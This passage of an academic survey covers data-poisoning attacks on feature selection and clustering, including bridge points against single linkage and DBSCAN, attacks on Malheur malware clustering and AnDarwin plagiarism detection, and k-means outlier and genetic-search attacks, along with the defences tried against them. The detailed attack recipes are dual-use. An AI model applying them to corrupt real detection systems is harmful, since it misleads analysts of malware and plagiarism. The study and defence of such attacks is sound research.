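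A decision tree classifies examples by testing one feature at a time, and a random forest combines many trees. Analysts often use these trees to rank features by how much each feature improves the splits. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) studies attacks on single trees, and *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) studies attacks on forests. There seems to be no published attack on the ranking itself.

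### Trimmed regression

Jagielski and colleagues proposed the TRIM defence alongside their 2018 attacks on regression. It assumes the defender knows roughly how many training points are clean, $n$. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of $n$ points, keeps the $n$ points with the smallest errors under that model, refits, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

There is a good reason to expect this to protect predictions. Suppose the attacker adds $\alpha n$ points and the defender finds the best possible subset and fit. The clean data is itself one of the candidate subsets, so the average loss on the chosen subset can't exceed the loss of the clean model. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the chosen points are clean. Their average loss is therefore at most

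$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{the clean model's loss}$$

With 75 points added to 300, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the limit is a third above the clean loss. In practice, TRIM may stop at a subset that isn't the best, but it kept prediction errors, including LASSO's, close to those of unpoisoned models.

That result concerns prediction error, not the selected features, and Jagielski and colleagues had designed their attacks against undefended models. The two-feature example shows how trimming can fail to restore the right feature. If the attacker adds six examples and the first fit selects only the irrelevant feature, as a fit to all 106 examples does, the largest errors occur on examples where that feature disagrees with the label. The feature agrees with the label in all six poisoned examples, so TRIM keeps them and removes six clean ones. This raises the irrelevant feature's correlation with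 the label from 0.113 to 0.18, and the feature stays selected.

A more thorough search wouldn't help, because the best subset by TRIM's criterion still contains the poison. Removing the six poisoned examples gives LASSO an objective of 0.4992, but removing six examples in which both features disagree with the label gives a lower objective, 0.4956, and leaves the irrelevant feature with the larger weight.

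### Robust sparse regression

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption*, proved that even an exhaustive search for the examples and features with the smallest regression error can't guarantee the right features. They proposed a robust version of the inner products that LASSO relies on. An ordinary inner product multiplies a feature's value by the response in each example and adds up the results. The robust version discards the products with the largest absolute values before adding up the rest, so a few extreme examples can't dominate the sum.

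Their guarantee applies directly to the selected subset and holds against any attacker who stays within its conditions, even one who knows the defence. The conditions are demanding. The clean features must behave like random draws from a well-behaved distribution, there must be enough clean examples, and the relevant weights must be large compared with the damage the corrupted examples can do. As the number of relevant features grows, each typically accounts for less of the response, so the method tolerates a smaller share of corrupted examples.

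The two-feature example doesn't meet these conditions, because every product there is 1 or −1 and none stands out. No other method could reliably solve it either, because the data alone doesn't show which examples to remove. A defender who knows that six of the 106 examples are poisoned might remove the true poison, which restores the original correlations. But they might equally remove six examples that support the relevant feature and oppose the irrelevant one, which leaves correlations of 0.02 for the relevant feature and 0.18 for the irrelevant one.

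Xiao and colleagues suggested work on robust LASSO as a starting point for defences, including a 2013 method by Nguyen and Tran. This method adds an adjustable correction $e_i$ to each response and penalises the corrections in the same way as the weights:

$$\min_{w,e}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Xw - e\rVert^2 + \lambda_w \sum_k |w_k| + \lambda_e \sum_i |e_i|$$

where $X$ is the matrix of feature values. Most corrections end up at zero, and the rest absorb the corrupted responses. Nguyen and Tran proved that it can identify the right features even when many responses are badly wrong. Their proof assumes that the features are random and that nobody has tampered with them. An attacker who adds whole examples chooses the features too, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also fits poorly with the small shifts in the earlier table, which are too slight to stand out.

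### Voting over subsamples

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, runs LASSO on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that LASSO selects often enough. This reduces the effect of chance, but on average a random half of a poisoned dataset contains the same share of poison as the whole. In the two-feature example, the relevant feature has the higher correlation in about 66% of random halves of the clean data. With six poisoned examples, the irrelevant feature has the higher correlation in about 55% of halves and the relevant one in 34%.

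Dividing the data into separate parts would give a guarantee, for the same reason that partition aggregation does for classifiers. Suppose the defender keeps any feature that at least 20 of 30 parts select. If 26 parts select a feature, removing six poisoned examples could change the choice in at most six of them, so at least 20 would still select it. But the PDF experiment had only 300 training files, so each part would contain ten, far too few to choose meaningfully among 114 features.

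The closest published evidence on voting as a defence for feature selection comes from *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, which trains several forests on different parts of the data and has them vote. In one test, 35% poisoning lowered a single forest's accuracy from 94.9% to 77.5%. With 21 forests, accuracy stayed at about 90% with or without poisoning, almost five points below the single forest's accuracy on clean data. The poison was untargeted, and the test measured prediction accuracy rather than which features were selected. There seem to be no published results on how well voting protects a selected feature subset from an attacker who expects that defence.

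### Tuning the penalty under attack

Most studies keep the penalty strength, $\lambda$, fixed while the attacker adds poison, although in practice an analyst would usually choose it again. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that fixed penalties make learners look more fragile than they are. They let the defender choose $\lambda$ using a trusted validation set and gave the attacker an objective that accounts for this choice. When $\lambda$ could adapt in this way, both the LASSO and ridge penalties reduced the damage to classifiers.

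Those results concern classification error, and a stronger penalty may not restore the right features. After the attack in the two-feature example, the irrelevant feature has a higher correlation with the label than the relevant one. As the analyst lowers $\lambda$ from a high value, LASSO first selects nothing, then the irrelevant feature, then both, so no value of $\lambda$ selects the relevant feature alone. A high $\lambda$ can limit the harm by keeping the weights small, but it does little to help an analyst who wants a correct list of features.

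### Other meanings of robust selection

Several methods with "adversarial" or "robust" in their names address problems other than poisoning. Some choose features that make the classifier harder to evade. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes a wrapper that scores each feature subset by the classifier's accuracy plus how much an attacker would have to change a malicious input to escape detection. *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks* applies a similar idea to a filter, which is faster because it doesn't repeatedly train a classifier. Both methods calculate their scores from the training data, so a poisoner might make an easily faked feature look secure.

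Other methods deal with chance variation in the sample. *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions* (2014) describes a method that keeps a feature only if its mutual information with the label very probably exceeds a threshold, which protects against accidental correlations in small datasets. The method assumes that nobody has tampered with the examples, so a large amount of consistent poison would increase the estimated probability that the wrong feature exceeds the threshold.

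Adversarial LassoNet, which Huang and colleagues introduced in July 2026, aims at stability under noise and misleading correlations. It builds on LassoNet, a neural network in which a feature can reach the hidden layers only if it also has a nonzero weight in a direct linear connection to the output. During training, the new version shifts each input $x$ a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that most increases its loss, then minimises a mixture of the original and shifted losses:

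$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x + r, y), \qquad r = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the shifted input. Huang and colleagues report that the selected features became 6.3% more reproducible on a set of coloured digits designed to contain a misleading correlation. On 87 samples from lung cancer screening, test accuracy rose by 5.3%. If a fifth of the samples were used for testing, the test set held only about 17, so the gain is roughly one more sample classified correctly.

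Adversarial LassoNet makes small, temporary changes to the inputs and leaves the labels the same. A poisoned example can have an ordinary input and a wrong label, or lie far from every clean example. The method would train on that example and its shifted copy as if both were genuine.

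## Poisoning hierarchical and density-based clustering by joining clusters

Clustering uses no labels, so an attacker who adds points can influence the result only by choosing where to put them. The gaps between clusters are often the most useful places. A bridge point is a point placed in such a gap so that the algorithm joins the two clusters.

### One point in a gap

Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6. An analyst clusters them with single linkage or complete linkage, cutting the tree at a distance of 2.5, or with DBSCAN, using a radius of 2.5 and a minimum of two points, counting the point itself. All three methods group 0 with 1 and 5 with 6. An attacker then adds a point at 3.

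| Method | Groups before | Groups after |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | {0, 1} and {5, 6} | {0, 1, 3, 5, 6} |
| Complete linkage | {0, 1} and {5, 6} | {0, 1}, {3} and {5, 6} |
| DBSCAN | {0, 1} and {5, 6} | {0, 1, 3, 5, 6} |

Under single linkage, the new point splits the gap of 4 between the groups into two gaps of 2, both below the cut. Under complete linkage, the new point is 3 away from the far end of either group, so it stays on its own, and the two original groups are still 6 apart.

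DBSCAN resembles single linkage more than its density-based description might suggest. Jiang, Jang and Łącki (2020), in *Faster DBSCAN via subsampled similarity queries*, describe it as building a graph that links any two points within the radius, then finding the connected components among the points with enough neighbours. If the minimum is two, counting the point itself, any point with a neighbour qualifies. DBSCAN then gives the same clusters as single linkage cut at the same distance, except that it marks isolated points as noise.

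The attacker may need more poisoned points when the minimum is higher. Suppose the first group also has points at 0.1 and 0.2, the second also has points at 5.8 and 5.9, and the minimum is four. The bridge at 3 has only three points within its radius, including itself, so it isn't a core point and can't connect the groups. Adding a second poisoned point at 3 raises the count to four and joins the groups.

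### Searching for bridges

An attacker can't find the point at 3 by following a gradient, because the attacker's objective has zero slope everywhere except at two jumps. In the single-linkage example, poison anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 joins the groups, and the clustering distance, which grows with the number of pairs grouped differently, is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.83. Poison anywhere else leaves the distance at zero.

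In their 2013 study, Biggio and colleagues considered trying many random changes instead and running the clustering algorithm after each, but judged that this would take too many runs. They used a shortcut based on the structure of single linkage. Cutting the tree into $k$ clusters breaks $k-1$ links, each between the nearest points of two neighbouring clusters. The attack considers only the midpoints of these links as candidates. In the example, the one broken link runs from 1 to 5, and its midpoint is 3.

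The attack adds one point at a time and never moves it afterwards. Biggio and colleagues tried three ways to choose among the candidates:

- **Bridge (Best)** runs the clustering algorithm once with each candidate and keeps the one that increases the clustering distance most. With 100 clusters, this takes 99 runs for every point added.
- **Bridge (Hard)** assumes that each candidate would merge the two clusters beside it, and estimates the damage without running the algorithm. On a clean clustering, merging clusters of $a$ and $b$ points gives a distance of $\sqrt{2ab}$, so this version prefers links between large clusters.
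- **Bridge (Soft)** makes the same assumption but replaces each point's cluster with a set of probabilities.

For Bridge (Soft), the probability that point $x_i$ belongs to cluster $c_k$ simplifies to

$$p(c_k \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{x_j \in c_k} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h}}{\sum_{\text{all } x_j} e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/h}}$$

where $h$ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. The researchers set it to the average distance between pairs of points. Their text says that a small $h$ blurs the clusters together and a large one separates them, but their formula does the opposite.

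The probabilities help with gaps that are too wide for one bridge. If the groups were {0, 1} and {8, 9}, a point at the midpoint, 4.5, would be 3.5 from each and join nothing. The groups connect only when the chain also has points at the next two midpoints, 2.75 and 6.25. The first two points give no benefit under Bridge (Best), so it favours merging two small clusters that are close together. Bridge (Soft) changes its estimates gradually and can favour a large merger that takes several points to complete.

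### Why a merger can break up other clusters

In the 2013 experiments, the algorithm always used the cut that best restored the clean grouping. In the four-point example, this choice defeats the attack because any cut between 1 and 2 separates the groups again and leaves the poison in a cluster of its own.

The lower cut can split another cluster if its points are more spread out. Suppose the data also contains a pair at 20 and 22.2, which the original cut of 2.5 kept together. After the attacker adds the point at 3, leaving the cut at 2.5 keeps the merger and gives a clustering distance of 2.83. Cutting below 2 undoes the merger but splits the pair, for a distance of only 1.41. The algorithm therefore chooses the lower cut, and the attacker, who aimed to join two clusters, has split a third one instead. The number of clusters rises from three to five, counting the poison point as one.

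### Experiments on single linkage

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of data. The first was artificial points in two banana-shaped bands, which single linkage divided into four clusters. The second was malware described by six features of its web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of web addresses. The third was images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, with each digit forming a separate cluster. For comparison, they also tried adding points at random and adding the best of $k-1$ random points at each step.

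The attacker knew the data and the algorithm in full. The table shows Split, the number of final clusters that each original cluster was spread across, apparently averaged over the original clusters.

| | Banana-shaped data | Malware | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean points | 80 | 475 | 990 |
| Features | 2 | 6 | 784 |
| Poisoned points | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Poisoning fraction | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Split, random | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
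| Split, best of several random points | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Split, Bridge (Best) | 2.40 | 1.49 | 33.9 |
| Split, Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 | 2.41 | 34.0 |
| Split, Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 | 2.76 | 33.9 |

On the banana-shaped data, all three bridge attacks produced similar clustering distances, even though Bridge (Best) split the clusters less. The total number of clusters rose from four to between 7 and 14, depending on the attack. With only five runs of 80 points each, chance could have affected these results considerably, and the standard deviation of the two highest Split values was about 1.4.

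On the malware data, Bridge (Soft) began to outperform the other attacks as the poisoning fraction approached 5%. The researchers attribute this to wide gaps between clusters, which Bridge (Best) ignored and Bridge (Hard) didn't always target. The most effective attacks left about 20 to 25 clusters. The paper gives the original number as about nine in one place and three in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

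The effect was most dramatic on the digits, where adding two poisoned images to 990 clean ones (0.2%) made the number of clusters jump to 100, the maximum the experiment allowed. This is probably because images of the same digit are themselves far apart in a space of 784 pixels. Once a bridge has halved the gap between two digits, a cut low enough to separate them also breaks many links within each digit.

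The limit of 100 clusters largely determined the Split values near 34. Three digits spread over 100 clusters must average at least 33 clusters each, and can average more only if some clusters contain more than one digit. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the final clusters were almost pure, since each contained images from an average of only 1.02 original clusters. But this average gives a cluster of one image the same weight as a cluster of 500. If 99 clusters contained a single digit each and one contained all three, the average would be 1.02 and the average Split 34. The mixed cluster could hold most of the images, so the averages don't rule out a large merger.

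### Why random points fail in high dimensions

In the four-point example, a random position between 0 and 6 has a one-in-six chance of joining the groups. If a bridge had to land in the right sixth of the range for every feature, the chance would be 1 in 36 with two features and 1 in 46,656 with six. Real bridges don't need to land in such a neat region, but the numbers fit the results, in which random points did some damage to the banana-shaped data and none to the malware.

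With 784 features, an image of random pixels has practically no chance of joining two clusters. If its pixel values are between 0 and 1, it is about 16 units from any image whose pixels are mostly pure black or white, much farther than the gaps an attacker needs to bridge. The algorithm puts each such random image in its own cluster and groups the other images as before. The poisoned images that did join clusters looked like a blend of two digits, such as a 0 and a 6.

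Biggio and colleagues argue that adding dimensions protects against random poison but makes clustering far more vulnerable to well-designed poison. The protection against random poison follows from the geometry. The claim about well-designed poison rests on a comparison of three datasets that also differ in size, cluster shape and the limit on the number of clusters, so the number of dimensions may not be the cause of the greater vulnerability.

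### Moving samples into another cluster

Dutrisac and Skillicorn suggested hiding particular samples, without disturbing the rest of the clustering, by placing them just outside the border of an existing cluster. Biggio and colleagues later tested a similar obfuscation attack, adding 100 images of the digit 3 to the 0s, 1s and 6s to try to get the 3s into the cluster of 6s.

For each 3, written as $a$, the attacker finds the nearest 6, written as $d$, and moves the image towards it in a straight line:

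$$a' = a + \alpha(d-a), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d_{\max}}{\lVert d-a\rVert}\right)$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance the attacker may move an image. The defender again had the most favourable cut, in this case the one that best preserved the separate cluster of 3s.

With small changes, the 3s remained separate but broke into two or three clusters. When $d_{\max}$ reached about 3 to 4, the 3s joined the 6s, giving the attacker almost exactly the intended clustering. The altered images still looked much like 3s.

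Larger changes made the attack less effective. Above a distance of about 4, the number of clusters rose from three back to four and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues explain that at a distance of 3 to 4, some of the altered images lay in the gap between the two groups and acted as bridges for the others. When the attacker moved them farther, they left the gap and the algorithm could again find a cut between the groups.

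An attacker might therefore do better by altering only a few 3s to form a bridge. Biggio and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it. If this worked on malware, a handful of modified samples could change the apparent family of many unmodified ones.

### Malheur

The 2013 malware test used a simplified system, and its attacker could choose any point within the range of the data. A year later, Biggio and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source malware clustering tool, under more realistic limits. Malheur runs each program in an isolated environment and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system. In the setup they tested, each feature is 1 if the program makes a certain kind of call and 0 if it doesn't. Malheur then rescales each program's feature vector to a length of 1.

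The attacker had to start from a real malware sample and could only add system calls, since removing one might stop the malware from working. The attacker therefore usually couldn't create a sample at the exact midpoint of a link. Instead, the attack copied one of the two programs at the ends of the link and added calls the other made until the copy was about equally far from both.

Suppose two programs each make ten kinds of call, with eight in common. After rescaling, they are 0.63 apart, which is more than the cutoff of 0.49 that the researchers used for the older of their two datasets. A program that makes all 12 kinds of call is 0.42 from each of them, so it joins their clusters. For other pairs, the best available copy can be farther from both programs than they are from each other, so adding it doesn't join their clusters.

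The older dataset contained 3,131 samples collected up to August 2009, and the researchers attacked half of them. Single linkage initially found 40 clusters. Bridge (Best) reduced them to five with 2% poisoning and to a single cluster with 5%. The Hard and Soft versions needed slightly more poison. Adding system calls at random had no effect on how the other samples clustered.

In a half of the dataset, which has about 1,565 samples, 2% poisoning is roughly 32 poisoned samples, and it reduced the number of clusters by 35. The number of poisoned samples needed therefore seems to depend on how many clusters there are to join and how wide the gaps between them are. If the same 40 clusters contained ten times as many samples, with gaps of the same width, the attacker would need no more poisoned samples, so the poisoning fraction would be about a tenth as large.

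The attack was less effective on the newer, 2013 dataset. It stopped making progress before all the clusters had merged, because the remaining candidate bridges were too far from the clusters they were meant to join. Biggio and colleagues suggest this happened because the dataset had fewer features, which gave the attacker fewer ways to build a bridge. But it had only slightly fewer, 78 compared with 85, and its larger cutoff, 0.63, should have made bridging easier. Wider gaps between the malware families could also explain the result.

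Although the attack was "less effective" on the newer data, the clustering distance still reached 250. If the distance follows the published formula, more than half of all pairs of samples changed.

The researchers tested Malheur without one of its normal features, which can save time by grouping a small set of representative samples, called prototypes, instead of the full data. They turned it off because choosing prototypes works somewhat like complete linkage and would have required a different attack. They also assumed that the attacker knew the cutoff. An attacker who didn't could guess a low value and place the bridges closer together, though this would take more samples.

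### Complete linkage

With a fixed cut, complete linkage never produces a cluster wider than the cut distance, but single linkage can. So in the four-point example, no amount of poison can make complete linkage put 1 and 5 in the same cluster.

Poison can still split clusters. Suppose the attacker adds points at 1.8 and 2.7 to the original four. Complete linkage first joins 1 to 1.8, because they are only 0.8 apart. The point at 2.7 joins this pair next, because it is 1.7 from the pair's far end, while the point at 0 is 1.8 from the other end. The resulting cluster stretches from 1 to 2.7. Adding 0 would make it 2.7 wide, just over the cut, so 0 and 1 end up in different clusters even though the attacker moved neither point.

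In *Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering*, Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) designed an attack for complete-linkage clustering and reported that it was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. Changing the linkage rule therefore blocks simple bridges but doesn't prevent poisoning in general.

### Bridges across DBSCAN clusters

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues thought that algorithms based on averages or density might resist poisoning better than single linkage. In *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) tested AnDarwin, a density-based system that looks for plagiarised Android apps. Crussell, Gibler and Chen had built AnDarwin to handle large collections and had run it on 265,359 apps from 17 markets.

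AnDarwin represents each app as a set of code features and groups similar apps with DBSCAN. If a cluster contains apps by more than one author, at least one author has probably copied from another. Merging the clusters of two honest authors would make both look like possible plagiarists. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a confidence attack, because the aim is to produce so many false alarms that the analyst wastes time on them or stops trusting the system.

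AnDarwin measures the similarity of two apps by the Jaccard index, the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two apps are neighbours if this is at least a threshold $T$. To connect two apps of equal size, the attacker builds a chain of invented apps, each of which replaces a share $x$ of the first app's features with features of the second. If the original apps have nothing in common, neighbouring links in the chain have a similarity of $(1-x)/(1+x)$. Setting this equal to $T$ gives the largest possible step, and the number of invented apps needed is

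$$\frac{1}{x} - 1 = \frac{1+T}{1-T} - 1$$

This is an upper bound, since apps that already share some features need a shorter chain. It holds when DBSCAN's minimum, $m$, is two or three points, because the neighbourhood of each link in the chain contains the link itself and a neighbour on either side. For larger odd values of $m$, Crussell and Kegelmeyer space the invented apps more closely so that each has enough neighbours to be a core point. This replaces $T$ in the formula with $T^{2/(m-1)}$. The table gives the results for example thresholds, rounded up to whole apps.

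| Similarity threshold $T$ | Minimum of 2 or 3 points | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 75 |

The attacker may need up to $2m$ further apps if the two original apps aren't core points. The attacker also needs more apps if the originals differ in size, because the smaller one has to be built up first. Each invented app can be up to $1/T$ times the size of the last, so with a threshold of 0.8, about ten steps make up a tenfold difference.

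Crussell and Kegelmeyer ran the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps, and found that a few mergers could greatly reduce the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy fell especially fast when they began with the clusters that contained the most original apps. The adjusted Rand index was much more sensitive to the mergers than two other standard measures of clustering quality.

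They planned all the bridges in advance, so a bridge might have joined a third cluster by accident. They checked for this by adding the bridges one at a time, and each merged exactly two clusters. Apps use only a few of the many possible features, so most of the feature space is empty. In a more crowded space, accidental mergers could reduce the number of bridges the attack needs.

Newer work relies less on the geometry of a particular algorithm. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate poisons and keeps the most harmful. It scores the candidates on a clustering algorithm that can take in new points without starting again, which makes the many trial runs practical. The researchers report that the attack works against HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that builds a hierarchy of clusters.

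### Stricter settings and removing the bridges

An analyst can make bridges harder to build by raising the similarity threshold or the minimum number of points. According to the table, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the length of the chain. But Crussell and Kegelmeyer point out that stricter settings also make AnDarwin miss plagiarised apps, since a copy with enough changes no longer counts as a neighbour of the original.

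They therefore tried to find and remove the invented apps. The defender takes one part of the data, attacks it with a chosen number of mergers, and trains a classifier to recognise the added apps by how much they look like outliers. The defender then uses the classifier to clean other data. Training on as few as five mergers restored almost all of the plagiarism detection accuracy, and the method worked as long as the defender had assumed fewer mergers than the attacker made. It was less stable when the attacker made many mergers and started with the clusters containing the most original apps.

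These results probably overstate how well the defence works. The classifier learnt from the same merging order that the attacker then used, and the researchers acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to know this order. If attackers expected the classifier, they could also surround each bridge with extra apps to make it look less isolated, although this would take more effort.

Chains can also form without an attacker. Held, Beer and Seidl (2019), in *Chain-detection for DBSCAN*, note that a few noise points can merge very different clusters, and present an algorithm to find such chains. A defender who used it against poisoning would still have to decide whether a chain was an attack, an accident, or a real connection between two groups, such as one malware family gradually evolving into another.

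## Poisoning k-means, spectral and deep clustering, and the defences tried for clustering

Under single linkage, one bridge point can merge two clusters. The centre of a k-means cluster is an average over all its points, so one extra point should matter less. Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013 that algorithms based on averages might therefore be harder to poison, though not necessarily more resistant to disguised samples. They were right about points placed in gaps between clusters, but k-means has a different weakness.

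### One distant point

K-means looks for the $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. For the points 0, 1, 5 and 6 with $k=2$, the best centres are 0.5 and 5.5, and the total is 1. Adding a point at 3 joined the two groups under single linkage. Under k-means, it raises the total to 5.17 but leaves 0 grouped with 1 and 5 with 6.

Suppose the attacker adds a point at 100 instead, and the algorithm starts with centres at 0 and 5. It assigns 0 and 1 to the first centre and 5, 6 and 100 to the second. The centres then move to the means of their groups, 0.5 and 37. The points 5 and 6 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch, leaving only 100 in the second group. The final groups are {0, 1, 5, 6} and {100}, with a total squared distance of 26. Keeping the original groups and adding 100 to the nearer one would give a total of about 5,950.

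K-means++, a popular way of choosing the starting centres, makes this outcome more likely. It picks the first centre at random and then favours points far from it. If the first centre is 0, the second has a more than 99% chance of being 100.

How far away the poison must be depends on the size of the clusters. Merging two clusters of $a$ and $b$ points, whose centres are a distance $D$ apart, raises the total squared distance by

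$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,D^2$$

The same formula gives the increase in squared error from attaching poison to a genuine cluster. If that increase is larger than the one from merging two genuine clusters, the poison gets its own centre. In the four-point example, merging the groups adds 25, and the poison succeeds anywhere beyond about 11.6. With two clusters of 100 points each, a single poisoned point must be about seven times as far from the nearer cluster as the clusters are from each other, and with 10,000 points each, about 71 times as far. One point is always enough if its value is unlimited, but in a large dataset it has to be very conspicuous.

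In the example, a single poison point is harmless if it must lie within the range of the clean data, from 0 to 6. The original grouping then has a sum of squared distances to the cluster centres of at most 5.17, while any other division of the four clean points has a sum of at least 14.

Limits protect small clusters less well. Suppose two tight clusters contain 10 and 1,000 points, and the allowed range extends as far beyond the large cluster on one side as the small cluster lies on the other. If an attacker puts 11 points, 1.1% of the data, at the end of the range opposite the small cluster, merging the two genuine clusters gives a lower clustering objective than absorbing the poison into the large one. If the small cluster was a new malware family, the analyst would no longer see it as a separate group.

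### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean of any dataset, whereas moving the median that far takes bad values in about half the data. One added point is enough to move the centres of k-means arbitrarily far when there are two or more clusters. That point is 20% of the data in the example but only a millionth of a dataset of a million points, so the breakdown point is practically zero for large datasets.

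García-Escudero and Gordaliza showed in 1999 that replacing the squared distance in k-means with a gentler penalty doesn't help. Using absolute distances turns each centre into a median, which is robust for a single group. But with two centres for the points 0, 1, 5, 6 and a poison point at 100, the total distance is 10 if the poison gets its own centre and 96 if the original groups are kept, so minimising the distance still gives the poison its own centre.

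Trimmed k-means, which Cuesta-Albertos, Gordaliza and Matrán introduced in 1997, discards a fixed share $\alpha$ of the points. It chooses which points to keep, $H$, together with the centres $c_1,\dots,c_k$:

$$\min_{H,\,c_1,\dots,c_k}\;\sum_{i\in H}\,\min_j\,\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2, \qquad |H| = n-\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor$$

In practice, the algorithm alternates between assigning points and moving centres, as k-means does, but ignores the farthest points in each round. In the example, discarding one point in five removes the 100 and restores the original groups.

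Trimmed k-means has no single breakdown point, because its robustness depends on the data. For example, an attacker might add two points at 100 to the data 0, 1, 5 and 6, which form two clusters. If the defender discards two of the six points, dropping both poisoned points leaves a cost of 1. Dropping 0 and 1 instead leaves the clusters {5, 6} and {100, 100}, with a cost of only 0.5, so the algorithm discards a genuine cluster and keeps the poison. Discarding just one point wouldn't help, since a centre would still move to 100.

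Trimming would work here if each group had ten points, because discarding two could not remove a whole group. When clusters are well separated and each is larger than the number of discarded points, trimmed k-means can withstand about as many bad points as it discards. It is weaker when clusters overlap or the analyst sets the number of clusters too high. Suppose, for example, that the analyst asks for three clusters from the points 0, 1, 5, 6 and 100, where 100 is the poison, and discards one point. Discarding 100 leaves a total squared error of 0.5, but so does discarding 0 and giving 100 its own centre, so trimming may keep the poison.

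### Moving one existing point

A distant point is easy to notice, so later attackers tried to do damage with points that look ordinary. They had no gradient to follow, and Biggio and colleagues observed that k-means responds to altered data in ways that are almost impossible to predict, because it depends on its starting positions. An attacker who can run the victim's algorithm can instead submit altered data, look at the resulting clusters and try again.

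Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2020), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, used this approach to alter a single existing point so that other points, which the attacker never touched, would change cluster. They called these untouched points spill-over samples. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and an approximate version of the distance measure, but not which algorithm the victim uses. The attack handles two clusters at a time:

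1. Cluster the data and find the centre of the cluster that should gain points.
2. In the other cluster, pick the point nearest to that centre.
3. Change the point's features, each within a set limit, and cluster the data again.
4. Measure how much the clustering changed, and use the results so far to choose the next change to try.

For the last step, the researchers fitted a smooth surface to the results of earlier trials and used it to guide the search. They found this more effective than a genetic algorithm or simulated annealing.

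A small example shows how the spill-over happens in k-means. With two points at 0, two at 5, ten at 9 and $k=2$, the best clustering groups the 5s with the 0s. The sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is then 25, compared with 26.7 if the 5s are grouped with the 9s. Suppose an attacker moves one of the 5s to 9. The sum is now 16.7 if the other 5 stays with the 0s but only 14.7 if it joins the 9s, so the best clustering puts it with the 9s too. Together, the two 5s kept the centre of their cluster closer to them. After one leaves, the centre moves towards 0, farther from the other.

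Chhabra and colleagues proved that such spill-over can occur in k-means when a suitable point lies close enough to the border. The theorem doesn't cover how often real data contain such a point. They also showed that, under certain conditions, an attack planned with a slightly wrong distance measure still works under the correct one.

Their k-means experiments produced small effects. Altering the measurements of one wheat seed among 140, such as its area and length, moved one other seed to the wrong cluster. Altering one of 400 recorded hand postures moved four others. The effect was larger with Ward's method, a hierarchical algorithm that repeatedly merges the two clusters for which the merger formula above gives the smallest increase. Altering one of 363 images of digits caused 24 images to change cluster. Ward's method never undoes a merger, so a whole branch of the tree may have moved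 together. The k-means and Ward tests used different data, so they don't show which algorithm is more vulnerable.

### A genetic search over many points

An attacker who controls more than one sample can spread the changes over all of them. Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, looked for a table of changes $\epsilon$, with a row for each sample and a column for each feature, that minimises

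$$\phi\big(f(X),\,f(X+\epsilon)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_0\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$$

where $X$ is the data, $f$ the clustering algorithm and $\phi$ a measure of how similar two clusterings are. $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_0$ counts the altered entries and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest single change, so the second term favours attacks that change few entries by small amounts. The attacker may alter only certain samples and may not change any feature by more than $\delta$.

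The search is a genetic algorithm that begins with one random set of changes. In each round, it selects an earlier set, favouring those that scored well, mixes its entries with those of the latest set and adds random variation. It then runs the victim's algorithm on the altered data to score the result. To save time, the researchers allowed only changes that moved a sample towards the centre of the target cluster. Their main experiments used 110 rounds, which required about 110 runs of the victim's algorithm.

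Cinà and colleagues proved that the search almost surely reaches the best possible attack if it runs for an unlimited number of rounds. In their image experiments, altering 80 pictures of 784 pixels each would give the attacker 62,720 numbers to adjust, and 110 trials can cover very little of that space. The measured damage may therefore be well below the worst case.

The genetic search and the one-point attack were compared on the same kind of data, with each altering only one sample. The limit on that change was half as large for the genetic search. The table shows how many samples changed cluster.

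| Data | Algorithm | Samples | One-point attack | One-point attack, pixels kept in range | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 1 and 4 | Ward | 363 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 8 and 9 | Ward | 354 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| MNIST, 1 and 4 | Ward | 400 | 11 | 9 | 9.1 |
| MNIST, 2 and 3 | Ward | 400 | 2 | 2 | 12.0 |
| Wheat seeds | k-means | 140 | 2 | not applicable | 2 |
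| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 | not applicable | 5 |

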